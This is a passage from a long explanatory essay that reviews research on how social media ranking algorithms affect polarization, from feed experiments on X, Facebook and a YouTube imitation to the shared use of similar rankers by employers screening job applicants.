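Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow while the algorithm is on. Suppose Maria uses the chronological feed and follows her local newspaper and a cycling club. She switches to the ranked feed, which shows her posts from an activist she had never heard of, and after a few weeks she follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows posts from everyone she follows. Similarly, a person who switches off the ranked feed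 after using it for years still follows the accounts on the list it helped to build.

The data on followed accounts fit this explanation. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on followed more accounts belonging to conservative activists than those who didn't, by 0.18 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.32). They didn't follow detectably more or fewer liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

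The researchers also checked what participants would see on a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm on than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed, a relative increase of 60%. The two groups did not differ in this way before the experiment.

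This is good evidence that a few weeks of ranking can change what someone sees after the ranking stops. The evidence that it also changes what they think afterward is less direct. The researchers surveyed people once at the end, so they never observed anyone who switched the algorithm on, changed their views, and then switched it off again. They infer that the views would last by combining results from people who switched it on and people who switched it off.

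The two groups might also differ in ways that affect the result. X uses the ranked feed by default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it, and people who want that much control might react more strongly to unfamiliar posts. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match in age, education and similar traits, but they concede they can't rule out differences in personality.

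If their explanation is right, a chronological feed is a poor approximation of a world without recommenders, because years of recommendations have already shaped the feed. Experiments that switch the algorithm off will therefore tend to underestimate its effects.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing a whole ranking changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content but less incivility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content.

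Researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted a participant's "For You" feed on X and reordered it before it appeared on screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. Posts with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile, and these made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

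The researchers ran two experiments in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign, with 1,256 participants in total. In each, participants saw their ordinary feed for three days, and then the extension changed the feed for half of them for seven days. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so that people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

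A day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did (interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points more when they saw more of them. The survey after the experiment showed no lasting effect on emotions.

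Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. The comparison is only about the size of the effect. Nobody measured the participants again after that survey, so how long the effect lasts is unknown. The intervals are also wide, and the first runs from almost no effect to twice the reported one. But the two experiments pushed in opposite directions and got opposite results, which makes them more convincing together than either would be alone.

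A 91% reduction and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. If warmth depended only on the number of hostile posts, the reduction should have had about four times the effect. The similarity might be due to chance, or the inserted posts may have had a stronger effect because they always came from the participant's own side, whereas the removed posts also included attacks from the other side.

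An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought this study directly challenged Guess and colleagues. I think the results are compatible, because a feed can contain something that makes people more hostile even if replacing the whole feed with a chronological one makes no detectable difference.

The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues doesn't establish that platforms could push down hostile posts with little harm to their business, as they suggest. They detected no effect on how often people reposted or liked posts, but people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, against 4.96% in the control group, a relative drop of 16%. The experiment was too small to distinguish that drop from chance, yet YouTube's engineers count a change of just 0.05% in their main measure as a gain. A platform would need a far larger trial to find out how much the change would harm its business.

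### What X's algorithm learns from angry replies

X's ranking may show users hostile posts because of how it treats replies. *Value misalignment of X's feed algorithm*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in August 2026, covered 715 American users. The researchers collected the users' feeds in September and October 2024 and asked them about values such as tolerance and dominance. People mostly followed accounts that reflected their values, but the algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with those values, according to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X*.

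Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, blames a feedback loop. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but X gave them much more weight than likes, so users who replied angrily to a post saw more posts like it. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and the researchers don't yet know why. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may reply more often to posts they dislike.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that this was no longer true. He said X knew that its reply predictor was the largest source of such posts and had given it a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July 2026, as Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports. The August code raises the reply weight for mutual followers' posts from 5 to 20, which adds 15 but only quadruples the weight. Bier claims that the change greatly reduced ragebait, but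 no independent measurement has confirmed this.

The PNAS study was observational, so it can't show how the extra posts affected the people who saw them. Combining it with the experiment on hostile posts doesn't establish that angry replies bring more hostile posts, which then make people colder towards the other party. Each step is plausible, but the two studies selected posts in different ways. A post can conflict with someone's values without being hostile, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts.

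### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

The experiments on X provide little evidence about Alice and Bob, whose feeds push each of them further towards what they already prefer. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested this idea in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants, using a website that looked like YouTube and had real videos and recommendations from it.

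In three of the experiments, participants first watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side. The site then offered four more videos, and participants chose one, watched it and chose again, up to five videos in all. For half the participants, two of the four recommendations agreed with the last video and two opposed it. For the other half, three agreed and one opposed it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

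The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12 points. But they had little effect on people's opinions on the issue, and the researchers mostly detected none. The clearest exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where they made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

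YouTube's own recommendations didn't become more extreme from one video to the next, so in their fourth experiment Liu and colleagues showed participants a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. They conclude from all four experiments that short exposure to more partisan recommendations has no substantial polarising effect, although they don't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups.

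### What a null result rules out

A null result can limit how large an effect is plausible. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the upper end of the 95% interval was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale averages several questions, each with five possible answers, so one step on a question is worth 0.25. An average shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of participants moved one step on every question and everyone else stayed put (0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04).

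The data therefore count against the claim that one session of slanted recommendations turns conservatives in general into extremists, but they are compatible with a shift of 0.01. A single session can't show whether such a shift would add up over many sessions or mostly wear off, like the yearly push in the earlier example of the angry feed.

A large effect on a few people would also be hard to detect. If one participant in a hundred moved by 0.5, halfway across the scale, and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.005. Liu and colleagues designed their first three experiments to detect average effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would almost certainly have missed a change this small.

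Most feed experiments have too few participants to detect small effects. The plan submitted for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady et al., 2026), a trial on the social network Bluesky, called for 1,600 participants, enough to detect effects of about 0.10 standard deviations. A referee objected that typical effects of algorithms on attitudes are much smaller, and cited an experiment on news and polarization with 17,635 participants. Its effect was one of the larger ones in the field, at 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants, because the width of a confidence interval shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

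Small samples are also a reason for caution about positive results. If the true effect is small, a small experiment will usually detect it only when chance exaggerates it. Gauthier and colleagues' estimate of 0.12 comes from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and its interval reaches down to 0.04, so the true effect could well be in the range the referee described. No published experiment has repeated their test of switching the algorithm on.

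The randomised experiments compare as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Platform and sample | Length | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, consenting US users | 3 months, 2020 | Chronological feed against ranked feed | Less time on the platforms; no detected effect on polarization or attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | X, 1,206 users | 7 weeks, 2023 | Ranked feed against chronological feed | Attitudes 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (0.04 to 0.21); no detected effect on affective polarization |
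| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | X, 3,759 users | 7 weeks, 2023 | Chronological feed against ranked feed | No detected effect on attitudes or affective polarization |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | X, 727 users | 7 days, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down against ordinary feed | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | X, 529 users | 7 days, 2024 | Hostile posts added against ordinary feed | 2.48 degrees colder to the other party (−4.79 to −0.17) |
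| Liu and colleagues | Imitation of YouTube, 8,883 people in four experiments | One session, 2021–2024 | Slanted against balanced recommendations, or increasingly extreme against equally extreme videos | Mostly no detected effect on attitudes; upper limit of 0.04 on a 0–1 scale for conservatives on gun control |

### The ranking and the rest of the platform

Gauthier and colleagues cite two studies in which other researchers paid people to leave a platform for a while. In 2018, deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. During the 2020 election, deactivation reduced Trump's net support in participants' self-reported votes, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

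Deactivation studies measure the effect of the whole platform. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses their friends' posts, their groups and the advertisements along with the ranking, and gains free time. Suppose that using Facebook with its ranked feed makes people 3 degrees colder towards the other party than not using it, and that using it with a chronological feed makes them 2.5 degrees colder. A deactivation study would find a difference of 3 degrees, while a study that only switched the feed to chronological order would find a difference of half a degree. Attributing all 3 degrees to the ranking would overstate its immediate effect sixfold.

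The remaining 2.5 degrees might still depend partly on the ranking. If people follow hostile accounts because the algorithm once recommended them, part of that coldness is a delayed effect of those recommendations. Deactivation removes these accounts from view, while a chronological feed keeps showing them. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could explain why deactivation has had political effects and switching off the algorithm has not.

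### What short trials of existing users cannot test

Everyone in the experiments on real platforms already used the platform being studied. Gauthier and colleagues' participants were about 50 years old on average, and three quarters of them had the algorithm on before the study began. Such experiments can't show how a feed affects a thirteen-year-old who has never known another source of news, or how that person will judge political claims at forty.

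Researchers could get closer to a first encounter by giving people new accounts. In Brady and colleagues' plan, participants would open Bluesky accounts and receive one of three feeds. A referee pointed out that anonymous accounts on an unfamiliar network leave out the friends, relatives and colleagues who make up much of ordinary social media. The participants would also be adults who had used other platforms for years.

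Researchers who randomly assign users to different feeds also can't detect any effect that reaches both groups. Suppose ranking makes people 5 degrees colder towards the other party, 2 degrees through their own feeds and 3 through conversations with friends whose feeds are ranked too. If researchers change the feeds of a thousand scattered people, their friends keep their old feeds, so the researchers can detect at most the 2 degrees. For the same reason, they would miss any effect of ranking on what politicians and journalists publish.

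Researchers could capture some of this by changing the feeds of whole towns and comparing those towns with others. That would need a platform's cooperation, and each town would count as little more than one observation, so the study would need many towns. Even then, people in every town would see the same national news, and a trial of a few months would be too short to show whether the change lasted.

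## Whether small effects on individuals add up across a society

An effect on individuals that is too small for any feed experiment to detect could still change a country if it builds up from month to month or spreads from person to person. Two short formulas show how much each possibility matters. They contain three quantities that have to be estimated, and researchers have measured only one of them reasonably well.

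### From one month to the next

Suppose a feed makes its users *e* degrees colder towards the other party each month, on the 100-degree feeling thermometer, and a fraction *r* of the coldness from earlier months survives into the next. After *n* months,

total shift = *e* + *er* + *er*² + … + *er*ⁿ⁻¹ = *e* × (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

If *r* is less than 1, the total approaches *e*/(1 − *r*). The table uses a push of 0.05 degrees a month.

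| Fraction surviving each month (*r*) | Time for half of a shift to fade | Total after 1 year | Total after 10 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 month | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 7 months | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | Nearly 6 years | 0.57 | 3.50 | 5 |
| 1 | Never | 0.60 | 6.00 | None |

The push is the same in every row, but the limit is fifty times higher at *r* = 0.99 than at *r* = 0.5. It would be hard to tell the rows apart in a year-long experiment. After a year, the totals at *r* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.99 differ by only 0.2 degrees, although the second limit is ten times the first. The intervals in Piccardi and colleagues' experiments on hostile posts were about 4 degrees wide or more. Narrowing them to 0.2 degrees with the same method would take roughly 280,000 participants.

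Measuring *r* directly would be easier. Researchers could change some people's feeds for a while, change them back, and survey the same people several times afterwards. If a shift of 2 degrees has shrunk to 1 degree a month later, *r* is 0.5. The experiments on X did not do this for attitudes, so they provide estimates of *e* but almost no information about *r*. Changes in which accounts people follow do seem to last, but these affect what people will see, and their feelings might fade anyway.

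The national trend puts a rough limit on how much these effects can accumulate. Piccardi and colleagues equate about 2 degrees with three years of growing hostility between American parties, which is about 0.06 degrees a month from all causes together. Their participants cooled by 2.48 degrees after a week of extra hostile posts, about 40 times that monthly change. If feeds regularly caused shifts that large and the shifts lasted, Americans' warmth toward the other party would have reached zero long ago. Most of the effect must therefore wear off, happen only once, or be offset by something else.

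### The baseball argument

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether small effects matter. The classic argument that they do is Robert Abelson's *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985). He asked members of a psychology department how much skill contributes to the variation in whether a baseball player gets a hit in a single turn at bat. The typical guess was 25%, but the answer is about 0.3%. On his figures, an average player gets a hit in 27% of turns and a clearly better one in 29.5%, so skill makes little difference in any single turn. Over a season of 550 turns, the better player gets about 14 more hits, and skill accounts for more than 60% of the variation in players' averages.

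Funder and Ozer (2019) argued in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that a correlation of 0.05 explains very little about a single event but can matter fairly soon if the event keeps recurring. The correlation between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being is similar in size, at about −0.06.

But hits accumulate because the scorer never erases one, so *r* in the formula is exactly 1. The player's skill doesn't accumulate, and the better player's advantage is still 2.5 percentage points in the last turn of the season. A reader's warmth towards the other party might behave like the total of hits, in which case ten years of feeds could change it greatly. Or it might behave like the chance of a hit, in which case the reader would be slightly colder throughout those ten years, but the effect wouldn't grow.

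In *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* (2023), Anvari and colleagues warn psychologists against assuming that small effects will grow. The co-authors include Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who estimated the share of well-being explained by digital technology. The group argues that anyone who calls an effect important should give reasons that others can check and account for processes that might counteract the effect, such as people getting used to it. They ask the same of anyone who calls an effect unimportant, so a small correlation alone doesn't show whether an effect matters.

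If social media gradually damaged its users' grasp of the facts, their ability to tell true claims from false ones should decline with use. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) tested this by following two large panels of Americans over time, one about the 2020 election and the other about COVID-19, using records of their online activity. He found no statistically significant decline associated with using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports an experiment that cut more than 15,000 people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months, which did not measurably change their beliefs either. Both results count against a build-up of false beliefs in individual users. They are weaker evidence about changes that reach everyone, because they compare people who live in the same society.

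### From one person to the next

People also influence one another. Suppose a feed gives everyone a push of *e*, and each person also moves by a fraction *b* of the average shift around them. Then

average shift = *e* + *b* × average shift

so the average shift is *e*/(1 − *b*). If *b* is 0.5, social influence doubles the effect of the feed. If *b* is 0.9, it multiplies the effect by ten.

In the previous section's example, the full effect is 5 degrees but an experiment on scattered people can detect only 2, so *e* = 2 and *b* = 0.6. Both groups in the experiment pick up the same 0.6 × 5 = 3 degrees from the people around them, so the difference between the groups is *e* alone. Recruiting a million scattered people from a large country would make the estimate of *e* more precise but would not help estimate *b*.

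If people respond to each month's average shift within that month, the two formulas combine to give a long-run total of *e*/((1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)). With *e* = 0.05, *b* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.9, the total is 1 degree, twenty times the monthly push.

Measuring *b* by watching people is hard because friends resemble each other for other reasons. They choose friends who agree with them, and they read the same news. Experiments on what people post offer some help. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) discusses a study in which George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from some users for six weeks. Those users' own posts became less toxic, which is evidence that hostility spreads from reader to reader through what they write. The study does not give a value of *b* for attitudes, since someone can write more politely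 without feeling any warmer.

The formula also assumes that *b* is the same however far people have already moved. Trivedi and colleagues point to threshold models, in which people change only once enough others have. In a well-known example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, a hundred people will each riot once a certain number of others have started. One person needs nobody else, another needs one other, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which brings in the second, and eventually all hundred riot. But if the person who needed one other now needs two, only the first person riots, even though the crowd is almost identical on average. If people adopt angry ways of posting like this, a tiny push could make a whole community angry, while a much larger push could do nothing if the community is far from its tipping point.

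Recommender systems may affect a society without changing anyone's own opinions. Programmable Mutter's *We're getting the social media crisis wrong* argues that misinformed individuals are a lesser problem with social media than "publics with malformed collective understandings". For example, a feed full of complaints about cyclists might leave everybody's opinion of cyclists unchanged but convince everybody that their neighbours hate them. The council might then drop a popular plan for a cycle lane. A survey that asked residents only what they thought of cyclists would miss this effect. The essay describes its argument as partly idiosyncratic and asks readers to treat it sceptically. Researchers could test it by asking people to estimate what others believe and comparing the estimates with what those others say.

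### What ranking teaches people to write

The most important change that reaches everyone is probably in the supply of posts. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (November 2026), Clementson describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. Ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson argues that this is why experiments can find mixed effects on persuasion even while ranking seriously damages the wider information environment.

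Suppose 20% of the posts people write about a town are complaints about cyclists, and ranking doubles the odds that a post in the feed is a complaint. Complaints then make up 33% of the ranked feed, compared with 20% of the chronological feed. Over a few years, authors notice what does well, and complaints rise to 30% of what they write.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference an experiment would find |
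|---|---|---|---|
| Before authors adapt | 20% | 33% | 13 points |
| After authors adapt | 30% | 46% | 16 points |

A researcher who compared the two feeds after authors had adapted would find that ranking adds 16 points. Compared with a town where nobody's feed had ever used ranking, ranking has added 26 points for people who use the ranked feed and 10 for people who switched to the chronological one. The control group in any experiment also receives those 10 points, so the experiment doesn't measure them.

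Selection can make the writing on a platform angrier even if no author is cynical or changes how they write. This happens when angry authors gain followers while calm ones get discouraged and leave.

The argument works only if ranking consistently rewards some kinds of post. The best evidence comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked timelines of 806 Twitter users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts those users followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked about every tweet. The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents or allies by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. These differences are much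 larger than the effects on attitudes that experiments usually find, so ranking seems to change what people see far more than what they think.

Ranking also rewarded political tweets that readers did not especially want. Milli and colleagues found that users valued the political tweets in the ranked timeline less than those in the chronological one, by 0.18 standard deviations. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the timeline was less angry and less partisan. But the improvement came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents remained about as common. A platform that switched to this kind of ranking might therefore teach authors to be less angry while still rewarding them for attacking people their readers already dislike.

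Trivedi and colleagues cite this audit to support their claim that recommenders produce polarisation as a by-product of success. The audit found that readers felt worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, immediately after reading the tweets the algorithm chose. Milli and colleagues leave open whether readers were more polarised a month later. They add that their comparison may understate the long-run effect on content, because the chronological timeline also contains whatever people have learned to write because of ranking. Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the company has since changed its algorithm.

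The next step in the argument is that people who post respond to rewards. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software trained to recognise moral outrage to study 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When users' outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had, and how much feedback their other tweets received. Positive feedback also increased outrage in two experiments on an imitation of Twitter, with 240 participants in total, which makes it more likely that feedback caused the change seen on Twitter.

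Brady and colleagues say this small effect could easily scale over time and across a network. But it cannot simply compound, because if a user's outrage grew by 2% every day, it would increase about 1,400-fold in a year. The effect on prominent people may matter more than growth over time. A politician whose outraged post spreads widely can receive a hundred times the usual number of likes, and millions of people may see the politician's next post.

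The same study provides evidence of social influence. People in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own views would predict, and their posts depended less on recent likes. They may have learned from the people around them how others expected them to talk. If so, a user could pick up the habit without being rewarded for it, or keep it after the rewards stopped.

These results concern feedback from people, which ranking only partly influences. Authors would still learn from likes on a platform with a chronological feed, just as newspaper editors learned from sales. To attribute a change in supply to ranking, we need to know what authors did when the ranking changed.

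The best-known case is Facebook, which in 2018 began giving more weight to comments and reactions in its ranking, with the stated aim of bringing people closer together. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents drew particularly many of both, especially the angry reaction, so the change may have favoured hostile posts. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents in which researchers described publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage as a result. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and attributed the rise to the new algorithm.

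This is unusually direct evidence, because the people who wrote the posts explained why they had changed them. But the figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour. Nobody compared the party with similar ones that didn't depend on Facebook, and a party that campaigns negatively has a reason to blame the algorithm. The case makes it likely that ranking changes what gets posted, but the size of the change is almost unknown.

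*Ranking for engagement*, by the economists Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a feedback loop in which users' behaviour affects which posts are visible, and visibility in turn affects behaviour. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. Models like this are useful for working out which weights are dangerous, but the size of the effect depends on assumptions about how strongly people respond.

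Experiments with better feeds can also miss changes in what people post. Researchers at Northwestern University designed a feed that demotes toxic posts and people who post constantly, and promotes constructive dialogue. Northwestern University (2026) reports that it reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. However, people had little reason to post differently, because nearly all their readers still had other feeds. If a platform gave everyone the new feed, people might post more constructively, or they might learn to write hostile posts that the software classified as constructive dialogue.

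### When whole regions come online

Some researchers have compared regions that got a new technology early with regions that got it late. The differences they find include the effects of local conversations and local media.

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combines data on the spread of 3G networks with surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, people approved less of their government as mobile internet spread. Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the government censored traditional media. Guriev and colleagues also report that in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties were unaffected.

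Changes in access to information can therefore affect politics on a large scale, even if experiments on individuals find little. But 3G brought people search engines, news sites and private messages as well as ranked feeds. Part of the effect seems to come from people learning the truth. News such as the Panama Papers, leaked records of offshore companies, raised perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G. In the few countries with the least corruption, mobile internet increased approval of the government. A recommender might have helped spread the news about corruption, but a chronological feed or a text message could have too.

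*The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of a single platform. Twitter became popular after an advertising campaign at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007. Some American counties happened to have more festival followers who joined that month, and those counties still had more Twitter users years later. Before Twitter existed, they had voted no differently from other counties, as far back as 1924. This makes it plausible that later differences in voting are due to Twitter.

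Fujiwara and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Donald Trump's share of the vote by 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. That changes the margin between two candidates by 0.4 points, and Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.2 points. A small effect can therefore decide a close election without accumulating, if it is present on election day. They found no detectable effect on House or Senate races, or on earlier presidential elections.

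The study measures the number of Twitter users, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the rest of the platform. Political content on Twitter leaned towards the Democrats, and tweets about Trump were 70% more likely to have a Democratic slant than a Republican one. Moderate voters may have reacted to those tweets or to Trump's own. Twitter began ranking its main timeline in early 2016, so the absence of an effect in 2012 is consistent with ranking being the cause, but it is equally consistent with the cause being Trump's first campaign.

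Comparisons between counties also miss anything that reaches every county, such as national television coverage of Trump's tweets. Comparing countries would capture more, but countries differ in so many ways that it would be hard to know what caused any difference in outcomes.

### What slows, cancels or reverses the build-up

Brady and colleagues found that feedback had less effect on users who had been tweeting for longer. This could mean that people get used to ranking and its effect soon stops growing, but it doesn't mean that the effect disappears. If the first month's push is 0.05 degrees, each later push is half as large as the one before, and nothing wears off, the total approaches 0.1 degrees. The limit is the same if the pushes stay constant and half the accumulated shift fades each month. But if the feed is switched off, the shift soon vanishes in the case with fading, whereas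 it is permanent in the case with habituation. Brady and colleagues explain their result in a similar way, suggesting that experienced users may have made larger adjustments earlier.

Platforms also react when authors learn to exploit their ranking. Trivedi and colleagues call aggressive optimisation "self-undermining", because it encourages others to adapt until the patterns it relied on no longer hold. If authors fill a feed with questions designed to attract replies, replies become a worse sign of interest, and engineers have a commercial reason to give replies less weight. X's labels for posts written to solicit replies are one such response. Such responses limit how far any one trick can spread, although authors will look for another that works under the new weights.

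Competition between authors can make posts angrier without changing who wins elections. If one party gains attention by attacking the other, the other can attack back, and neither ends up with a larger share of the feed than it had at the start. Their effects on voters' choices may largely cancel out, but the posts stay angrier because a party that returned to calmer ones alone would lose attention. A study of election results would then find little effect, even though the way politicians talk had changed a lot.

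A platform's political influence can also change direction. Fujiwara and colleagues found that Twitter moved voters away from Trump in 2016 and 2020, whereas the 2023 experiment on X found that its algorithm moved users in a conservative direction. The first study measured the effect of the platform as a whole and the second measured the effect of its ranking, and the two effects can differ in direction. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing* cites a 2022 study which found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries before Musk bought the company. Still, a platform whose owner, users and ranking weights change every few years is unlikely to push in one political direction for generations.

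Suppose a feed pushes people 0.05 degrees a month in one direction for five years, then at the same rate in the opposite direction for five more. If nothing fades, they end up where they started. If *r* is 0.99, they end up about 1 degree from where they started, in the direction of the later push, because more of the earlier shift has faded. Reversals like this would not undo a bias that stayed the same under every owner, such as a preference for posts that provoke replies.

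Feeds may also push different people in opposite directions, as they did Alice and Bob. If half the population becomes 1 degree warmer towards a party and the other half 1 degree colder, the party may win the same number of votes, but the two halves are 2 degrees further apart.

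## What changes when many institutions rely on the same kind of ranking

Employers that use software to sort job applications are ranking people instead of posts, and a human may never read an application that scores low. If other employers use similar software, the same person may be rejected everywhere for the same reason. These rejections add up, whereas opposite effects on voters may cancel out in an election. Experiments on feeds could not detect such rejections, because they can happen without changing anyone's opinions.

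A monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. How much this matters depends on who uses the ranking and whether anyone considers anything besides it.

### Rankings of people, news and public business

Hiring offers the most direct evidence. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game records of at least 50 current employees from random records in its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not. This system is related to a news feed but differs from one because it compares each person with a fixed cut-off and selects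 for resemblance to existing staff rather than for engagement.

An employer could read the applications its software rejected, but it rarely will when positions average 2,404 applications each. Applicants cannot bypass the score. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 report that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, and a 2023 article that over 60% of the Fortune 100 use one vendor, HireVue. Both figures are second-hand and a few years old.

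Recruiters also search for candidates on LinkedIn, which ranks profiles by how likely they are to interest the recruiter. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the first few recruiters scroll past someone, the platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing the profile. The candidate cannot get around the ranking, though a recruiter can by going to a careers fair. Hedden and Raghavan give no figure for how many recruiters depend on the search results.

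Colleges buy software to manage enrolment. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 2021 estimate that five to ten prominent vendors supply it, using markedly similar methods. The estimate doesn't show how many colleges use the software or how many students it affects.

Readers of personalised news can get around the ranking by opening another site. But Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) complained in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* that nobody measured what people saw in personalised media the way companies such as Nielsen had long measured audiences for traditional media. In *The Social Responsibility Stack*, Basir (2025) imagines a city that recommends civic information to its residents and uses their clicks to help set its agenda. Groups that rarely click would become less visible, and the city would hear less from them, though residents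 could still attend a meeting. The example is not evidence that any city does this.

### One applicant and ten employers

Suppose Nadia, a good applicant, applies to ten employers, and each wrongly rejects good applicants one time in five. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they share one ranker that always gives the same answer, the chance is one in five.

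| Separate rankers among the ten employers | Chance that all ten reject Nadia | Chance that all ten accept her |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 9.8 million | 11% |
| 5 (two employers each) | 1 in 3,125 | 33% |
| 2 (five employers each) | 1 in 25 | 64% |
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 80% |

In every row, Nadia gets two wrong rejections on average. Sharing a ranker concentrates errors on fewer people without producing more of them. Someone who checked each employer's error rate separately would therefore see no difference between the rows.

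*Picking on the Same Person* calls this concentration outcome homogenization and measures it as a ratio:

homogenization = (share of people who fail with every decision-maker) / (share expected if the decisions were independent)

A ratio of 1 means that failures coincide no more often than they would by chance. With one shared ranker, the ratio in Nadia's example is 0.2/0.2¹⁰, or about 2 million.

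But human interviewers don't make independent errors either. Hedden and Raghavan cite research that hiring managers tend to underestimate people who speak with a non-native accent. Suppose one good applicant in ten has such an accent, and ten employers, none using software, each wrongly reject 80% of these applicants and about 13% of the others. Each employer's overall error rate is still one in five. Yet about one good applicant in 93 is rejected by all ten, more than 100,000 times the rate if their errors were independent.

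A shared ranker should therefore be compared with people whose prejudices already partly overlap. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who met prejudice at one firm thus had a reasonable chance of meeting less of it at another, but would lose that chance if every firm used the same ranker.

### Do shared systems fail the same people?

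The 2022 experiments tested what happens when models share components. In one set, Bommasani and colleagues trained models on German credit records or US census data to predict outcomes such as employment and income. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different records from the same source. Both sets of models had nearly identical error rates, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The effect was also larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit for group discrimination might not detect it either.

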